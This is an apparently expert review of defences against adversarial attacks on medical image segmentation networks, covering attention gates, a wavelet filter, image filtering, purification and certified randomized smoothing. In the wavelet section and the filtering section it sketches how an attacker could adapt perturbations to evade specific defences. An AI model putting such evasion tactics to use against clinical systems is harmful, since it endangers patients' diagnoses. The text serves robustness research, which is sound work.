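Attention gates use coarse features, which cover more of the image, to select which fine features the skip connections pass on. On lung nodules under the L-infinity attack, they recovered 16 points of Dice, while adversarial training of the plain U-Net recovered 39. Neither network with wider context helped consistently. The gates slightly lowered the thyroid score, and the Mamba network did better than U-Net on the thyroid, worse on the liver and about the same on lung nodules.

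The adversarial training procedure, as printed, follows the sign of the gradient within a per-pixel limit, but it also raised U-Net's score under the L2 attack, from 0.769 to 0.837. The protection therefore extended to a second norm, although He and colleagues had objected that adversarial training depends on particular attacks. The study does not report scores for adversarially trained models under its third attack, which concentrates on high frequencies.

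The lung images are a poor test of anatomical context, though. The researchers cropped each image to the nodule plus a margin of 10 pixels, then enlarged the crop to 128 × 128, so the other lung, the ribs and the heart are not visible. Cropping also reveals the nodule's position. If a nodule is round, a network that always predicted a centred disk 20% wider than the nodule would have a Dice score of 0.82 under any attack. A high score under attack may therefore partly reflect a tendency to predict round shapes in the centre.

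### What does the wavelet filter remove?

The wavelet method has three parts. A module at the bottleneck gathers horizontal and vertical context with long, narrow convolution windows. During training, the method adds small random noise to the feature maps at many layers. A filter at the input splits each 2 × 2 block of pixels into an average, two directional differences and a diagonal difference. It keeps the average, scales the directional differences by learned factors and deletes the diagonal difference.

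The thyroid experiments added these parts one at a time. Under the L-infinity attack, the baseline scored 0.406. Adding the context module raised the score to 0.502, adding noise raised it to 0.628, and adding the wavelet filter raised it to 0.654. The wavelet filter, which gives the method its name, contributed least, while the context module contributed nearly 10 points. This is some of the better recent evidence that context helps, although the module's strips of three or five positions on a coarse map capture far less context than comparing every pair of positions would.

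The filter contributes little because it removes only some perturbations. If an attacker changes the four pixels of a 2 × 2 block by +8, −8, −8 and +8, the pattern is purely diagonal and the filter erases it. If the attacker changes all four by +8, only the block's average changes, and the filter passes the whole perturbation on. An attacker who knows about the filter can therefore change all four pixels in each block by the same amount. The network also adds the filtered features to features from the unfiltered image, so even the diagonal pattern gets through.

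The study reports no attack of this kind or any other designed against the method. It describes PGD as using a "standard step size and budget" but gives neither value, so its scores cannot be compared with those of other studies. The method does not add its feature-map noise at test time, which at least removes one common source of misleading gradients.

The reported results also contain inconsistencies. The text attributes the results of the three-attack comparison to the thyroid images, while the table's caption attributes them to the lung nodules. The caption is probably right, because a later table repeats the same values for lung nodules and a separate table has other values for the thyroid. However, U-Net's Dice score under attack is 0.376 on both datasets, while its Jaccard indices differ, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. One of the other networks has identical Dice and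 Jaccard scores on lung nodules, which would almost never happen with averages over real, imperfect masks.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. With adversarial training, the wavelet method scored 0.871 under attack, almost the same as the 0.873 its ordinarily trained version scored on clean images. The study does not give the clean score after adversarial training, so we don't know how much the attack lowered it. The non-local context encoder's lung results were hard to accept because they also showed almost no loss, and the same checks would settle whether this result holds. I trust the 0.763 for plain U-Net more, because adversarial training has held up under such checks elsewhere and nothing else in that network should obstruct the gradients.

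### Filtering the image before segmentation

Filtering is attractive because a hospital could add it to a network it has already bought. Dietrich and McShannon tried three filters on the attacked thyroid scans from their 2026 study. One blurred the image and applied a median filter. Another averaged the predictions for five randomly resized and blurred copies. The third was similar, but it also shifted, brightened and added noise to its five copies, and it gave more weight to predictions that agreed with the majority.

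| Defence | Clean | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Average of altered copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote of altered copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

All three recovered between 28% and 36% of the Dice lost to the speckle attack. None had a statistically significant effect against the frequency attack, but with 31 test images, a small benefit could have gone undetected.

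This result is consistent with the strength of the blur, which has a standard deviation of one pixel. On a 256-pixel image, it keeps 89% of the amplitude of a wave with 20 cycles across the image, 65% at 38 cycles and 4% at 102. The frequency attack alters a band that starts between 5 and 38 cycles and ends between 38 and 102. A stronger blur would remove more of this band, but also more of the texture and edges that the network needs.

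Dietrich and McShannon describe the loss of performance on clean images as negligible, which is true for Dice, but the blur and median filter also changed the kind of mistake the network made. On clean scans, the share of nodule pixels that the network found rose from 0.76 to 0.81, while the share of its marked pixels that were really nodule fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The filter made it draw larger masks, with or without an attack. The distance between predicted and true boundaries, which would matter to a clinic that measures nodule width, grew from 33 to 41 pixels on clean scans (at the 95th percentile, which ignores the worst outliers). Under the speckle attack, every filter also increased this distance slightly, even as Dice improved.

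The attacks were not designed to get past the filters, as the study acknowledges. An attacker could easily adapt them by submitting the images to the filtered system and keeping those that did the most damage.

### Purification and invented detail

More elaborate filters try to make the attacked image look natural again, which researchers call purification. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a form of purification for a classifier of everyday photographs, using attacks designed for each compression method. With JPEG, which an earlier study had recommended as a defence, a ResNet-50 classified only 0.24% of photographs correctly at an attack budget of 8 grey levels.

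Neural compressors that produce realistic pictures did better. The best two kept about 21% accuracy at 8 levels, compared with 9% and 12% for less realistic settings of the same programs. At 16 levels they fell to between 6% and 8%. Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself gives some protection and that gradient masking does not explain it, although their attacks mostly ran for only 10 steps. They also report that other researchers defeated a well-known purifier based on a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, then tested their own improved version only against the attack that had broken the original.

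Realistic compression has a drawback for medical images because it replaces fine detail with plausible invented detail. This does no harm when it changes the leaves in a photograph of a tree, but on a radiograph it may replace a faint nodule with what looks like healthy lung. A second problem is that the most damaging transfer attack on volumetric medical scans worked much like JPEG compression itself.

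### Voting over noisy copies

The defences discussed so far have been shown to work only against the attacks tried on them. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, segments each copy, and takes a vote at every pixel.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how to do this for whole masks. A pixel gets a label only if that label's probability under the noise is above a threshold τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the pixel blank. Every labelled pixel then keeps its label under any perturbation whose L2 size is at most

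R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674 because 75% of a normal distribution lies below the point 0.674 standard deviations above the mean.

The formula comes from the worst case. A perturbation moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the label had probability τ before, moving the centre by a distance d cannot lower that probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − d/σ), however the network behaves. At d = R this bound is Φ(0), or one half, so the label keeps its majority for any smaller shift. The argument doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

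Abstention makes the method practical for segmentation, because without it one uncertain pixel on a boundary would set the radius for the entire image. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the program estimates them from a limited number of copies. When it runs a separate statistical test on each of 262,144 pixels, some will pass by chance. Fischer and colleagues therefore correct for multiple tests, so that the guarantee holds, at a chosen confidence, for all the labelled pixels at once.

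That correction is strict. With 100 copies, τ = 0.75, a 512 × 512 image and 99.9% confidence, a pixel must get the same label in about 96 or 97 copies. If the label's true share were exactly 75%, it would appear in 97 or more copies about twice in a billion tries, which is below the correction's starting limit of about four in a billion.

### Certified masks for lungs and skin

An ordinary segmentation network does badly on images with that much noise. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before segmentation. A diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into a picture over many small steps, so it can also start partway, from a noisy picture. The program picks the step whose noise level matches σ, scales the image to fit, and predicts the clean image in a single step.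 Going through all the intermediate steps was slower and gave worse results, probably because the model then invents detail.

This resembles purification, but the guarantee does not depend on the denoiser resisting attack, because the theorem treats the denoiser and the segmentation network as one function and holds for any function. A bad denoiser would only cause more abstentions and more wrong labels.

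Laousy and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model that had learned from everyday photographs, and they did not retrain it for medical images. They tested the method on five datasets, including JSRT and ISIC 2018, with 20% of each for testing. With τ = 0.75, noise of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gives radii of 0.17, 0.34 and 0.67. These are the certified Dice scores for ResUNet++, the best of three networks:

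| Radius | Lungs | Heart | Collarbones | Abstained, chest | Skin lesions | Abstained, skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 5% | 0.85 | 3% |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 8% | 0.83 | 4% |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 12% | 0.77 | 6% |

Without noise or any guarantee, the same network scored 0.97 on lungs, 0.94 on the heart and 0.93 on collarbones. The defence therefore lowers the lung score only slightly but greatly reduces scores for thin structures. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, equal to the full range from black to white, and the denoiser cannot restore the edges of a bone a few pixels wide.

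The Dice scores are higher because they leave out the abstained pixels. Suppose a pair of lungs covers 70,000 pixels and the method abstains on 10,000 of them. Of the other 60,000, it finds 54,000 and misses 6,000. If it also wrongly marks 6,000 pixels outside the lungs, the certified Dice score is 0.90. If the abstained pixels counted as missed lung, the score would be 0.83. In the paper's pictures, the abstained pixels collect around the collarbones, where someone reading the image would most want an answer.

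Laousy and colleagues compared this with Fischer and colleagues' original method, which needs a network trained on noisy images. At the smallest radius, the original was slightly better on lungs, with a score of 0.96, but at the largest its score fell to 0.07. The comparison at the largest radius is unfair to the original method, because its network had trained only with noise of 0.25 and was tested with noise of 1.0. Training with noise did, however, lower the lung score on clean images from 0.97 to 0.91.

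### How large is a radius of 0.67?

A radius of 0.67 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of a 512 × 512 image by one grey level has an L2 size of

√(512 × 512) × 1/255 = 512/255 ≈ 2.0

The certificate at 0.67 therefore covers a change of about a third of a grey level at every pixel, which is less than an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. It also covers larger changes to fewer pixels, such as 8 levels at about 460 pixels or 32 levels at about 29. For the skin images, which have three colour channels, the change at every pixel is about a fifth of a level in each channel.

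Successful attacks are larger than the certified radius. On radiographs of the same size, Bortsova and colleagues destroyed almost all overlap with the true masks by changing pixels by 2.6 grey levels, an L2 size of up to 5.2. Ozbulak and colleagues imposed false skin masks with an average L2 size of 3.88. The budget of 32 grey levels used by He and colleagues allows an L2 size of 32 on their smaller radiographs, 48 times the certified radius. The smoothed networks may well resist some of these attacks, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

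More noise would give a larger radius, but at this threshold the noise would need a standard deviation of 3 to cover a change of one grey level in every pixel. Raising the threshold would also enlarge the radius, but with 100 copies it cannot go much above 0.82, because even a unanimous vote would then fail the test. A higher threshold would therefore require many more copies. Each copy requires a run of the diffusion model, which has 552 million parameters (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*). This computation is needed every time the program is used, whereas adversarial training adds computation only once, during training.

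The two most similar lung results, 0.90 for smoothing and 0.963 for the non-local context encoder, therefore mean different things. The smoothing score is a lower bound because no perturbation within the radius can push it lower, leaving aside the blank pixels and a 0.1% chance of error per image. However, it only covers changes that nobody would bother to make. The encoder's score applies to changes that would matter, but it is an upper bound because a better attack could only reduce it.

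### Fewer blanks, and a possible use for context

Smoothing suits medical images better than street scenes. In their companion paper, Laousy and colleagues used the same approach with a transformer on street photographs and had to abstain on 53% of pixels at a radius of 0.67, compared with 12% for the chest radiographs.

In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of blanks by allowing broader labels. If the votes at a pixel are split between "car" and "truck", their method certifies it as "vehicle". It uses a separate set of noisy copies to set how broad each label is, so that the final statistical test stays valid. They tested it on street and everyday scenes. In medicine, it might suit a scan with several labelled parts of a tumour, where the label "tumour" would still be useful. It cannot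 help with a lung mask, because the only label broader than "lung" and "background" covers the whole image.

Wide context makes one kind of certificate harder to obtain. The guarantee described above assumes that an attacker could use the entire budget on each pixel separately. If every label depended only on a small neighbourhood, the attacker would have to divide the budget between distant parts of the image, and a method could certify a limit on how many labels change at once. Fischer and colleagues note that such methods exist, but modern segmentation networks commonly rely on global information.

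Smoothing does not have this problem, and the non-local context encoder might be most useful with it. The encoder's averaging works best on noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, which is the kind smoothing adds. If the encoder made lung labels steadier under random noise, more pixels would reach the 96 or 97 votes they need. Anyone could test this by smoothing the same lung network with and without the encoder and counting the pixels left blank. The test uses no attack, so the result would not depend on an attack's strength.
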